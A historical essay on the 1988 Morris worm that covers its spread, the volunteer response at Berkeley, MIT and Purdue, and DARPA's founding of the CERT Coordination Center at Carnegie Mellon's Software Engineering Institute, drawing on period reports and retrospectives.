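# How the Morris worm led to the CERT Coordination Center and FIRST, and what an AI incident community would share with that founding

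## The Internet of 1988 and the Morris worm

The Morris worm was a program that copied itself between computers on the research Internet on the night of 2 November 1988, slowing or stopping thousands of them. Within five weeks DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had announced a coordination center for computer emergencies, and in 1990 eleven teams formed the body now called FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. What made it possible to found these two organizations, and how many of the same conditions would hold for a community handling AI incidents?

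Security teams use the word "incident" for an event that harms, or could harm, computers, networks or the people who depend on them. Potential harm matters in this case because the worm destroyed no data, and much of the alarm was about what a slightly different program might have done.

### A network without a manager

In its report on the worm, the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, counted more than 500 separate networks and over 60,000 computers on the Internet at the time, all using a common set of rules for addressing and routing messages (GAO 1989). The oldest of the networks, ARPANET, began in 1969 as a DARPA experiment in packet switching, which breaks a message into small units that travel separately and reassemble at the destination. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational military traffic to a second network, MILNET, which the Defense Communications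 Agency paid for and ran. Both networks carried only unclassified material. The National Science Foundation added a third large network, NSFNET, in 1986 to link its six supercomputing centers, and by September 1988 about 290 campus networks had connected to it through regional networks. The Department of Energy, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services ran research networks of their own.

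The users were mostly researchers, not only in computer science but also in physics, chemistry, astronomy and medicine. They sent electronic mail, moved files and ran jobs on distant supercomputers. People doing government-sponsored work generally paid nothing. A 1987 White House estimate put federal spending at about $50 million, while universities had invested hundreds of millions in local and regional networks. The number of host computers listed in a network database grew from about 200 in 1982 to about 20,000 in early 1987, then tripled in the next two years.

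No single organization ran the Internet. Each network had its own operations center, and each site decided how well to protect its own computers. A DARPA official told GAO that this arrangement gave the Internet the flexibility it needed to grow. The five research agencies had set up an informal coordinating committee in 1987, but the aims GAO listed for it (joint research and development, shared resources, lower costs, international links) did not include security. The people in charge of the computers at each site were often researchers who did the job part-time.

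A Berkeley researcher estimated that about three-quarters of these machines ran some version of Unix, an operating system that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed in its own variant and that several manufacturers had adapted. Berkeley's networking software also let users keep a list of other machines from which they could log in without a password. These "trusted hosts" were convenient for anyone who worked on several computers a day, but they also meant that an intruder on one machine could often get into others. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two members of the MIT group that analyzed the worm, pointed out that this design was flawed because the receiving computer trusted a machine, which it knew only by its network address, and did not check who was using it.

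The research community had knowingly accepted this trade-off. Six days after the worm appeared, DARPA staff wrote in a memorandum that research systems often gave up security for function, performance and flexibility (the memorandum is now in the file of the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team*, 1988). Highly secure systems of the day relied on physical isolation and cleared personnel, which would have defeated the purpose of an open network.

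### How the worm spread

On each new machine, the worm gathered the names and addresses of other computers from files that any user could read, then tried several ways to break into them. Two relied on flaws in server programs, which answer requests from elsewhere on the network. Sendmail, which handled email, had a debugging feature that let a sender put commands in place of the recipient's address, and many vendors and sites had left it switched on. The other program, fingerd, answered queries about a computer's users. It did not check the length of a query, so one that was too long could overwrite neighboring memory and make the machine run the sender's instructions.

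The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept scrambled passwords in a file that any user could read, so a program could scramble its guesses the same way and compare the results without triggering any alarm. The worm tried the account name, the user's names, a built-in list of 432 words and then the computer's online dictionary. The Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991) wrote in *The Internet Worm Incident* that this method broke more than half the passwords at some sites. A correct guess often opened accounts on other machines too, because people reused passwords and some machines accepted logins from trusted hosts without a password.

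Once the worm got into a machine, it planted a short starter program that fetched the main program from the attacking machine. The main program then began attacking other machines. It could run only on Sun-3 and VAX computers with Berkeley-derived Unix.

Many documents of the time, including GAO's, call the program a virus. Eichin and Rochlis defended that name with an extended comparison to biology. Spafford preferred "worm", the name that prevailed, because the program ran and spread on its own, whereas a virus has to attach itself to another program and wait for someone to run it.

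### Why machines stopped

Robert Tappan Morris, who wrote the worm, meant it to use little computing time and escape notice, not to stop machines. *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), a federal appeals court's ruling on his conviction, gives the clearest account of his design. To limit duplicates, each new copy checked whether the machine already held one. A defender could defeat the worm by making clean machines give a false "yes", so Morris had it install itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often copies would arrive at the same machine.

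Programmers who reverse-engineered the code described the rule a little differently, saying that one copy in seven skipped the check and never shut down. Spafford thought this was probably the main cause of the overload. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on errors in the check itself. Copies that arrived within seconds of one another could miss each other, a heavily loaded machine could respond too slowly for the check to work, and a copy that was due to quit did so only after a long round of password guessing and attacks. These causes reinforced one another, since a machine with many copies attacked its neighbors faster and a slower machine was worse at rejecting new copies.

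The worm raised the load average, a measure of how many processes are waiting for their turn to run. Spafford wrote that a gateway machine's load average was normally below 10 in off-hours. At the University of Utah, the load average climbed to 100 within about an hour of infection. On Princeton's main university computer, it reached 68 before the machine crashed.

The worm did little else. It left no delayed-action code, altered no files and almost never gained the privileges of a system administrator. Computer experts told GAO that with small changes the program could have erased files or altered data unnoticed for weeks, but the DARPA memorandum said that a properly configured operating system would have prevented wanton destruction of users' files. That claim seems too strong, because the worm had broken into ordinary users' accounts and could presumably have done anything there that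 the users could.

### How many machines, and at what cost

Most accounts say the worm infected about 6,000 computers. The number goes back to an interview that two MIT officials gave a Boston television crew on the evening of Thursday, 3 November. They said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 machines were infected. The host count came from a presentation to network engineers the month before, but the infection rate, as Eichin and Rochlis later admitted, "was a pure guess". Some reporters explained that applying MIT's rate to the whole Internet would give as many as 6,000 infected machines, while others reported that at least 6,000 had been hit.

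There was little reason to expect MIT's infection rate to hold elsewhere. According to Spafford's chronology, the University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attacks in twelve hours but had no susceptible machines. At the research institute SRI, between a third and a half of some 120 computers were infected. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was a more accurate estimate. Spafford first wrote that the worm had infected less than 5 percent of machines, which would be under 3,000, but *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, a retrospective Spafford wrote for a 2003 conference, gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. A report from Stanford that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines conflicts with the lowest estimates. The speed of the spread is also uncertain. DARPA staff believed the worm had infected more than a thousand computers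 by midnight, while a chronology in the same Department of Defense file gives a count of about a thousand at four in the morning.

The number of infected computers can safely be put in the low thousands. It could have been 6,000, but there is very little evidence for that figure. No official count exists, partly because no organization was responsible for making one, as GAO noted.

Cost estimates are even less precise. The Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million for the whole Internet. An association of computer security companies announced about $96 million, which a commission at Cornell University dismissed as "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". Individual sites had better information. NASA's Ames Research Center put its loss at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, nearly all of it staff time, and the appeals court cited a range of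 $200 to more than $53,000 per installation. The number of infected machines was a poor guide to a site's costs. At the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, the worm attacked only one or two computers, yet the staff spent an estimated 500 hours on the episode, including capturing a copy and checking that their other machines were clean.

### Morris and his trial

Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell and a recent Harvard graduate. His father was chief scientist at the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), part of the National Security Agency. Morris began writing the worm in October 1988 and released it from a computer at MIT to hide its connection with Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he called a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning that arrived too late to help.

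For a long time, people could only guess at Morris's motive. He declined to speak to the Cornell commission, which concluded that he had acted alone and, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, could suggest only "the unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker". Spafford, writing before the trial, objected to people who excused the release as an experiment or a prank. He agreed that the code contained nothing destructive, but said it also had no means of stopping the spread and was too complicated to have been started by accident. The appeals court later said that Morris had aimed to demonstrate how weak network security was. That aim fits the lack of a destructive payload, but it fits less well with the trouble he took to hide the worm, since a demonstration eventually needs an audience.

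Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO had warned that the law was untested in cases of this kind and that a program arriving by electronic mail, a permitted way in, might not count as unauthorized access. A jury convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He was the first person convicted under the act, according to *The Morris Worm*, a later retrospective.

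On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove he intended to cause a loss. The Second Circuit disagreed, because an earlier version of the law had required a guilty state of mind for both the access and the damage, and Congress had kept that requirement only for the access. The government therefore had to prove only that he meant to enter computers without authorization. His right to send mail to those computers did not help him, because he had used the mail program to break in rather than to send mail.

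### Nobody to call

The worm exposed a gap in how attacks were detected and reported. Network operations centers watched connections, and the worm's traffic looked like any other. The MILNET monitoring center saw nothing unusual and learned of the attack only from telephone calls early on Thursday morning. GAO reported that people who found the worm on their own machines did not know whom to tell or how.

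Finding a trustworthy fix was just as hard. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting advice and could not tell which patches worked or who had written them. Eichin and Rochlis asked how anyone could know, late at night, that a patch bearing a respected Berkeley programmer's name really came from him. They also asked whom to call to reach the manager of a distant university's network at three in the morning.

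Several people had told Berkeley about sendmail's debugging feature years before the worm, but the next release still had it switched on. Some sites, including an MIT project, turned it off themselves. Others had received their software without the source code, the readable form that a programmer can change, and had to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. That could take six to nine months if the fix came with the next regular release. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws. Officials at one large vendor told GAO that a single fix could require about a dozen different patches, that mailing them could cost millions of dollars, and that the company did not always know who its customers were. Berkeley posted its fixes openly, which was faster but also helped intruders find the flaws.

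A response team, as security specialists now use the term, helps a defined set of users prevent and handle incidents. Those users are its constituency, and they may share an organization, a network or a type of computer. On the night of the worm, Livermore put together a team of six whose constituency was one laboratory. No team served the Internet as a whole, which had half a million users by one estimate of the time.

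## How experts at many sites stopped the worm in two days

No team was responsible for the Internet as a whole, so the people who stopped the worm were mostly programmers and system managers acting on their own initiative. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center brought many of them together with government officials to review what had happened. *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) gives a chronology in Eastern time, compiled from the participants' presentations. It warns that the exact sequence was difficult to determine, and some entries need correcting, partly because sites had reported in three time zones.

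### The first fix

The chronology begins at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, 2 November, with the entry "Cornell detects virus", though probably nobody at Cornell had noticed anything by then. The time matches Cornell's mail logs, which an NCSC analyst studied afterwards. According to Eichin and Rochlis, he found tests of the sendmail attack going back to 19 October, either the launch or a last test just after 5 p.m. on the Wednesday, and a second infected Cornell machine two minutes later. The first reports from elsewhere came from Stanford and the RAND Corporation at about 9 p.m. An hour later, staff at Berkeley saw an unusual load on a gateway machine. By 11:40 p.m. they knew the program was arriving through sendmail and trusted logins, and they began turning off network services.

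Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center, who was working with the Berkeley group that night, sent the first public warning to a mailing list for network specialists. In *Internet VIRUS alert*, Yee (1988) named five sites under attack, gave a Berkeley telephone number and advised people to switch off the affected services. The NCSC chronology puts this message at 11:28 p.m. on Wednesday, which was California time, or 2:28 a.m. on Thursday on the East Coast.

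Berkeley had a fix for sendmail by about 4 a.m. Keith Bostic, a programmer in the group that maintained Berkeley's Unix, published it shortly before 6 a.m., with instructions for sites with and without the source code. He told managers to disable the debugging command, rename the compiler and the linker, and kill suspicious processes. Renaming the two programs was the most useful step, because the worm needed them both to assemble itself on a new machine, however it got in. The sendmail change alone gave much less protection. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried it on one computer at 6:30 a.m. and found that the worm could still get back in.

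Bostic posted the message publicly and mailed it to people he knew, asking them to pass it on. One was Spafford at Purdue, who could not read his mail at 7:30 a.m. because his machines were overloaded. He got to it soon after 8 a.m. and forwarded the fix to more than 30 other administrators. Spafford wrote that most of them had heard nothing about the worm until then. His message took until 9 p.m. to reach the University of Maryland.

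### The second flaw

At 11:30 on Thursday morning, the Defense Communications Agency closed the "mail bridges", the gateways between ARPANET and the military network MILNET, for almost a day. The closure came too late to keep the worm out of MILNET, since it had entered the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, a MILNET site, before midnight on Wednesday.

The worm was still spreading through fingerd. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out how at about 8 a.m. on Thursday and emailed a colleague, Mike Karels, who did not see the message for about twelve hours. In the early evening, the MIT group noticed an attack from a machine they had thought immune because its sendmail had the debugging command turned off. The worm was running there under a user name that only the finger service used, so they suspected fingerd and telephoned Berkeley, which confirmed the suspicion. Bill Sommerfeld, a programmer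 at Apollo Computer and MIT, then read the fingerd source code, guessed that an overlong query was overwriting memory, and proved it with a harmless program that sent back the word "Bozo!".

Two programmers at Purdue found the same flaw at about the same time. Spafford wrote that a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the campus, while Eichin and Rochlis heard that it had reached people who did not recognize its importance in the rush. Someone at the University of Rochester posted a full description at 7:21 p.m. By then four sites had found the flaw separately, the first more than eleven hours earlier.

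Bostic posted a repaired fingerd at 10:18 p.m., but the text was corrupted in transit, and many sites had no usable copy until Friday. Purdue had found a simpler defense that didn't require changing any program. The worm tried to store a file called "sh" in a directory for temporary files, so a system manager could block it by creating a directory there with the same name. Spafford announced the defense at 9:20 p.m., after repeated tests.

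### Taking the program apart

Programmers could close the holes without knowing what the worm might already have done. People feared that it was secretly altering files or had left behind something that would activate later. To find out, programmers had to disassemble it, turning the machine code into readable instructions, and then decompile it, rebuilding a version in the programming language its author had used.

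At MIT, most of the people who analyzed the worm belonged to a volunteer student computing group. They had decoded its hidden text by 9 p.m. on Thursday and began decompiling seriously after midnight. One of them divided the routines among the others. They also ran the worm on a small separate network, behind a bridge that limited traffic to the outside, and watched which machines it tried to attack. People at Berkeley were decompiling the worm at the same time.

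Donn Seeley of the University of Utah was on the Berkeley team that decompiled the worm. His paper *A Tour of the Worm* (1989) reports that the team had "largely decompiled" the program by Friday morning but had a complete version with comments only on 11 November. The NCSC chronology is therefore somewhat too neat in listing MIT as finished at 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at 9 a.m. Still, by Friday morning both groups understood enough to say that the worm destroyed nothing. The fixes were already out by then, so the decompilation mainly provided reassurance, which mattered a good deal to managers deciding whether they could trust their own files.

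The mail bridges reopened at 11 a.m. on Friday, and Livermore rejoined the network at noon. By 6 p.m., 49 hours after the chronology's first entry, the worm was "pretty much eliminated," according to Clifford Stoll, a Harvard astronomer who had been alerting network operators since early Thursday.

Some copies of the worm survived. The Ballistic Research Laboratory had connected a protected computer to the network late on Thursday to catch a copy, and it caught one at 12:30 a.m. on Saturday, 5 November. Network monitors recorded infection attempts until early December. Spafford knew of sites that were still disconnected after three weeks because their managers doubted that they were safe.

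### A warning that took two days

Morris's friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, posted his anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, to the same mailing list as Yee's. In a few lines, he advised managers to rebuild sendmail, turn off a service for running commands remotely, and stop fingerd from overwriting memory. Nobody at Berkeley or MIT yet knew about the fingerd flaw. Wang discovered it more than four hours after Sudduth's post, and Berkeley's fix came almost nineteen hours after the post.

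To hide his identity, Sudduth connected from a Harvard terminal directly to a mail server at Brown University. Every server that handles a message adds a line with the time, so the warning can be traced from Brown onward. Eichin and Rochlis printed these lines from the copy that reached MIT.

| Server | Time received (Eastern) | Time since posting |
|---|---|---|
| First machine at Brown | Thursday, 3:34 a.m. | – |
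| Mail relay of CSNET, a computer science network | Thursday, 3:47 a.m. | 13 minutes |
| SRI, which ran the mailing list | Saturday, 2:23 a.m. | about 47 hours |
| MIT's Project Athena | Saturday, 5:59 a.m. | about 50 hours |

The delay was about twice the usual figure of 26 hours, so Seeley's "almost two days" is close to right. The 26-hour figure appears in the NCSC chronology, and Eichin and Rochlis broke it down into 20 hours at the relay and 6 more on the way to MIT. These numbers come from subtracting the clock readings without accounting for a change of date or for SRI's server being on Pacific time.

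The warning spent nearly all of that time at the relay. It had arrived there within minutes, but the relay's operators then shut the machine down to fight the worm. Mail was also held up at SRI. Two Berkeley programmers told the MIT group that the only way to get mail to the list quickly was to phone a particular SRI employee and ask him to process the queue by hand. Sudduth could hardly do that, because he had sent the warning anonymously, and nobody could call him back with questions. He later explained that he had not wanted to say how he knew.

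If the message had been delivered promptly, the Berkeley group would probably have had a fix out on Thursday morning instead of Thursday night. Readers had little reason to trust an unsigned message, especially one whose author added that he hoped it was a hoax. But fingerd was a very short program, and anyone with the source code could have checked the claim quickly.

### The cost of disconnecting

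Many other sites did what the relay's operators had done. At NASA Ames, staff shut down machines one by one and pulled out the cables, as one of them recalled in Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30*. Livermore cut its connection before 5 a.m. on Thursday. The Department of Energy advised its seven ARPANET sites to leave the network at 10 a.m.

Disconnecting was a sensible decision for a single site. It was simple and kept the worm out, and in the early hours of Thursday nobody could rule out that the program was destroying data. But the fixes traveled over the same network as the worm, so a disconnected site could not receive them or report what it had learned. If it normally relayed mail to other sites, they stopped receiving fixes through it too. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) cites a Defense Communications Agency account that listed disconnection among the problems caused by the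 lack of central coordination.

Turning off only the mail service was worse. Sites did this because the worm seemed to arrive by mail, but it could still get in through fingerd or with a guessed password, and the people dealing with it could no longer receive advice by mail. Staff at the MIT Media Laboratory recognized this problem in a notice they posted at 3:10 a.m. on Thursday, which said that mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

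Disconnection also slowed the analysis. Late on Thursday, the MIT group believed they had seen infected machines exchanging messages with a computer at Berkeley, which would have meant the worm was sending information to somebody. A graduate student had recorded traffic that could confirm this, but the recording was on a disconnected machine, so he had to go back to his laboratory to check it. He found no such traffic. The worm's author had tried to make it send a message to that computer, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything.

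Some sites left only one or two machines connected, for communication and study. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside links, and Eichin and Rochlis thought this was why the two groups could work together.

### What the sites reported

Los Alamos National Laboratory had the worst experience of the sites that reported to the meeting. It heard of the worm through official channels. Livermore told the Department of Energy's headquarters at 5:30 a.m. on Thursday, and headquarters told Los Alamos at 9 a.m., three hours after Bostic had published the sendmail fix. The laboratory then waited most of the day for a copy. Its account says the first patch came on Thursday evening, although the chronology lists fixes arriving at 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. The researchers complained that most of the information they received was inaccurate and that follow-up was rare. News often passed from one nontechnical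 person to another before reaching anyone who could use it, and by then it was hard to interpret.

Livermore did better than Los Alamos. Its improvised team kept in touch with Berkeley by telephone, handed out a memo at the laboratory's three gates as employees arrived, and explained the fixes to a meeting of 300 people. By noon local time on Thursday, the team had installed the fixes on all the laboratory's computers. Both sites were Department of Energy laboratories, so the official channel probably mattered less than Livermore's direct line to the people writing the patches.

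The Ballistic Research Laboratory, which designed weapons systems, spent 500 hours of work on the worm, probably mostly out of caution. Army rules required each computer to have its own defenses against the network, and the staff would not reconnect until they had written programs to check all their machines for traces of the worm. They kept six four-line telephones in use throughout. The Computer Science Laboratory at SRI estimated that it spent three hours. Its staff considered themselves lucky, and its computers listed few other machines for the worm to attack.

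Even the best-connected groups had trouble verifying each other's identities. At 5:45 on Friday morning, the MIT programmers called Berkeley to exchange decompiled code. Bostic was not there, and the person who answered his telephone suspected that the caller was the worm's author. The MIT group gave him a number that he could look up in the network's public directory and call back. He never called, but the exchange went ahead. A site manager who knew no one at Berkeley had even fewer ways to check a patch of uncertain origin.

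### Why the informal network worked

Participants in the NCSC meeting agreed that what they called the computer science "old boy network," rather than government personnel, had stopped the worm. A Defense Department review a week later credited "a few talented people" and the nature of the worm.

Responders relied on people they knew for much of what formal procedures would otherwise have provided. Bostic could send his fix to a few people and expect them to believe it and pass it on. Spafford's list of correspondents grew during Thursday into a mailing list called "phage", which eventually had more than 300 members. Eichin and Rochlis found it invaluable because it included many of the right people and kept working when other channels failed. But online contacts were less useful when the network itself was in trouble, and Spafford told Dark Reading that many of the responders who knew one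 another online did not have one another's telephone numbers. People without these contacts often learned of the worm from newspapers or television.

Sites without the Unix source code could only wait while others investigated the worm. Eichin and Rochlis observed that every site that responded quickly and made real progress had the source. They also thought that universities had done better than government and commercial sites. Specialized tools mattered less than source code, at least at MIT, where the analysts worked mostly by hand with an ordinary disassembler and a manual for the machine.

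The affected machines also ran closely related software, which helped the responders. One group at Berkeley maintained the code it all descended from, so the people best able to write a fix were easy to identify, and one fix could serve a very large number of sites. The same uniformity had let the worm spread. If the worm had attacked several unrelated systems, fewer machines of each kind might have been at risk, but the responders would have needed different experts for each, and often only the manufacturer would have had the source code.

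The response also benefited from luck. Berkeley's annual Unix workshop was due to open on the Thursday morning, and about 40 leading administrators and programmers were in town for it. Several joined the effort, including Seeley from Utah, Chris Torek from the University of Maryland and Dave Pare from a private company, who brought his own decompiling tools. These three visitors were among the seven people Eichin and Rochlis listed as the Berkeley team. Seeley noted that the visitors' own sites were in trouble while they were away, but having so many experts in one place that day was still a great advantage to the overall response. The worm's failure to limit its own copies was also lucky, because a quieter program would have gone unnoticed for longer.

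Spafford judged the response less favorably, calling it largely ad hoc and saying that it had led to duplicated effort and to a failure to get valuable information to the sites that needed it. The failure to share information was more serious. A few dozen people lost some sleep decompiling the worm twice, but the two groups could check each other's results, whereas the hours lost because Wang's message sat unread had no such benefit.

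In Spafford's main example, Purdue discovered on Thursday afternoon that machines with the sendmail patch were becoming infected again. He wrote that Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than twelve hours without publicizing it. That is a little unfair to Berkeley, because Bostic's first message mentioned other routes of attack and recommended renaming the compiler and linker. But it did not say plainly that patching sendmail alone left a site vulnerable, and busy managers evidently missed the point.

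The informal network also had no agreed way to decide what to keep secret. On Saturday, members of the phage list argued over whether to publish the decompiled worm. Most groups with a copy decided to describe how it worked but withhold the code, since someone could add a destructive line or two and release it again before sites had repaired their machines. No one had the authority to enforce this. The following Wednesday, a programmer at Purdue released a disassembled copy, which was much harder to reuse than the decompiled code. The NCSC telephoned several people at the university to have it removed, and the matter reached Purdue's president before someone deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the NCSC had been heavy-handed and had worried about the wrong thing, because any infected site could easily have produced the same listing. Rumors about the code then led some reporters to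 believe that a second outbreak had brought down the network, and the MIT group had to tell them there hadn't been one.

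## How DARPA created the CERT Coordination Center

Within two weeks of the worm, officials and researchers had drawn up three plans for handling the next attack. All three included some kind of coordinating body, but they differed on who should run it and whom it should serve. A proposal for a larger national center was still on its way to the Secretary of Defense when DARPA started its own center at a research institute it already sponsored, and the national center was never created.

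### Eleven recommendations

More than 75 people attended the review meeting that the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) held on 8 November. About half of the people on the attendance list gave the Fort Meade address of the National Security Agency (NSA), the NCSC's parent agency. Six came from universities, and others came from the national laboratories, the armed services, the FBI and the CIA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that wrote security standards for unclassified federal computers, sent three people. Nobody on the list worked for a computer manufacturer, although manufacturers would have to write many of the fixes in any future attack. NIST co-hosted a separate meeting for Unix vendors and users on 2 December.

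The participants agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations and listed a coordination center first. NIST and the NSA would support it jointly. Site managers would report problems to the center and get solutions from it, and it would record both. It had to offer help at any hour, though at night one person with a beeper would be enough. The participants thought it might later grow into a national command center for government and private networks.

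The participants listed a response team separately. Each operating system needed its own experts, many of whom worked for the manufacturers, and a single center could hardly employ them all. The participants therefore wanted someone to arrange in advance for the right people to start work quickly in an emergency.

The participants also recommended an emergency channel that did not depend on the network, which had carried both the worm and the fixes. They proposed a bank of telephone lines connected to digital recorders, which would send out patches and news of the network's condition.

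The participants also wanted a single federal contact for the press. Staff at nearly every site had spent a lot of time answering reporters, and the participants worried that news organizations would pick up wrong information from one site and repeat it to another.

Although NSA staff were the largest group at the meeting, the participants advised the government to stay in touch with the "old boy network" of programmers who had stopped the worm. They reported that these programmers were willing to support government initiatives, but that "their consensus support and trust is required". A government center that lost their trust could still have collected reports, but it would have had trouble finding anyone to solve the problems.

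The remaining recommendations were more specific:

- standard procedures for checking where a patch came from and whether it contained malicious code, along with legal protection for a "good samaritan" whose fix went wrong
- a central place for infection reports, for which the NCSC had already set aside a bulletin board on its Dockmaster computer
- a role for law enforcement in the planning, because the response to an attack produces evidence
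- training for system operators, some of whom had refused to believe that a German hacker had broken into their machines in 1986
- new backup standards, since an exact copy of an infected disk would have preserved the worm as well
- a common set of tools for analyzing hostile programs

The NCSC cautioned that a recent law, Public Law 100-235, had made NIST responsible for the security of unclassified federal systems and left classified ones to the NSA. The recommendations covered both kinds of system, so neither the NCSC nor NIST could carry them all out alone. The two agencies began writing a detailed plan for the work.

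### An action team of elite programmers

William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA's Information Science and Technology Office had spent 72 hours answering calls about the worm and helping Berkeley and MIT work together. Both agreed afterwards that they never wanted to do it again, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, which drew on interviews given more than 25 years later. They attended the NCSC meeting on 8 November and wrote a memorandum to DARPA's director dated the same day. The Department of Defense kept a copy of the memorandum in its file on the worm.

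Scherlis and Squires proposed a National Computer Infection Action Team, which would mainly coordinate the response to an attack. It would also check rumors of attacks, because in May 1988 reports of a virus about to strike had caused a rush of defensive work across the community, and the virus turned out to be a hoax. DARPA staff reused many of their procedures from that episode when the worm appeared. Between emergencies, the team would be a place to discuss prevention and raise awareness, perhaps through publications.

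The team would have three levels. At the top, an Executive Group of generals, admirals and officials of similar rank would give the team enough authority to act fast. In the middle, an Action Group would handle working-level government business. Both groups would include people from the armed services, the NSA, NIST, the National Science Foundation and the FBI. Below them, an Associates Group, which the two men called the heart of the team, would bring together elite systems programmers from industry, government and research.

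Appointment as an Associate was meant to be an honor. A new group would be formally selected each year, and membership would mark a programmer as one of the most accomplished in the field. Former Associates would remain available for advice but would not be expected to respond as quickly. The memorandum justified the yearly rotation as a way of representing the community. The people who stopped the worm had done so without being asked, and many had neglected other work. Public recognition was probably also meant to give such people a reason to volunteer again, and it might persuade their employers to let them.

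A small permanent staff would keep a database of experts and run a well-known network mailbox and a toll-free telephone number. The team would have two computers, one on the Internet and one connected only to the first, through a protected link. If the Internet failed, experts could reach the second computer by dial-up or other special access. It would serve much the same purpose as the telephone recorders proposed at the NCSC meeting, but experts could also use it to exchange information with each other.

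Scherlis and Squires, wary of making things worse, wrote that an informal, open process had removed the worm quickly and that any formal replacement "must be at least as efficient as the current process". They asked for clear channels of communication and for the best technical people to have the power to work together. A board of generals and admirals probably would not have made the programmers faster. Its value would have been in persuading agencies to cooperate, which the programmers could not do on their own.

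### The plan for a national center

The Defense Department's after-action team had a broader view. Its chair was D. Diane Fountaine, director of information systems in the office of the assistant secretary responsible for communications and intelligence. The members included Brigadier General Phillip Bracher of the Defense Communications Agency, NCSC director Patrick Gallagher, and Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research. The team met on 14 November according to its summary report, but on 15 November according to the Secretary of Defense's letter to the Secretary of Commerce.

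The team, which had both the NCSC's proceedings and the DARPA memorandum, recommended setting up a central coordination center "as quickly as possible". The center would be national, staffed day and night, and possibly an extension of an existing communications center. It would take reports of vulnerabilities as well as attacks, coordinate solutions, confirm who had written a fix and act as the only contact for the press. It would also have emergency communications, the power to recall key staff, and access to senior decision makers when needed.

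The NCSC and NIST would design this center together, with technical help from DARPA. It would deal mainly with unclassified systems, but the team wanted to extend its procedures to classified networks. The Joint Staff, the military headquarters at the Pentagon, was already studying the risk to those networks.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was starting work on a prototype for DARPA, and the team recommended modeling the national center on it. The agencies approved the report by telephone on 18 November, so DARPA seems to have committed to the SEI by then.

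### A handshake with the SEI

The commitment came from a conversation between Fields and Larry Druffel, the SEI's director. According to Claims Journal, they ran into each other on 14 November and agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh. If the date in the after-action report is correct, Fields also discussed the national center that day.

*Trusting Infrastructure*, Slayton and Clarke's 2020 history of incident response, draws on a later interview with Richard Pethia, an SEI program manager. It reports that DARPA and the SEI drew up a charter and put Pethia in charge with only "a handshake agreement". The two organizations did not have to negotiate a new relationship, because the SEI already operated under DARPA's sponsorship, with an Air Force command as executive agent. The meeting may have been accidental, but Druffel was an obvious person for Fields to ask.

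DARPA said publicly that it chose the SEI because the institute had close ties to the Defense Department, defense and commercial industry, and researchers. It also argued that computer security was "primarily a software problem", so the center fit naturally in an institute whose job was to move new software technology into defense systems.

At the end of March 1989, the SEI had 14 visiting staff members from outside organizations, six from industry and eight from the armed services and government agencies, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Quarterly Update* (1989). One came from the NSA. Nine more companies signed agreements to exchange information that quarter. But most of these connections were with defense contractors, and the center would also need good relations with the companies that sold Unix. Scherlis also had a personal connection to Carnegie Mellon, since he had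 worked there before he joined DARPA, and he later returned.

DARPA did not choose the SEI for its expertise in computer security. The institute's projects covered topics such as the Ada programming language, real-time systems and how contractors managed software development. Of the projects listed in its update, only the new center was devoted to security. Slayton and Clarke found that some of the center's first staff had no experience in computer security, and that most were not part of the network that had stopped the worm.

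Berkeley and MIT had far more of the relevant knowledge than the SEI, but the center could do without many experts of its own if its job was to find experts elsewhere and connect them. Outsiders may also have found the SEI easier to accept than some of the alternatives. It did not sell an operating system, it had not written the flawed programs, as Berkeley had, and it was not part of an intelligence agency. DARPA gave none of these reasons, so they are only guesses, but the last one fits the warning about trust from the 8 November meeting.

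The SEI's greatest advantage was probably that DARPA could act without waiting for other agencies. DARPA sponsored the SEI, so a DARPA official and the institute's head could agree on a prototype in one conversation. The national center needed the Commerce Department's cooperation, and the after-action team also wanted letters sent to the Justice Department and the government's personnel office.

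### The announcement

DARPA (1988) announced that it had set up a Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, for research users of the Internet. The team included experts in research laboratories and industry who would respond in emergencies. The SEI in Pittsburgh housed only the team's Coordination Center, which would support these experts and organize their work. This is the origin of the full name, CERT Coordination Center, usually shortened to CERT/CC.

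DARPA said that computers and networks were too varied for any single organization to keep enough expertise on staff to deal with every threat, so the solutions had to come from an organized community of experts. The center would build a network of contacts, including site managers, companies, senior officials and investigators. It would also help researchers find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

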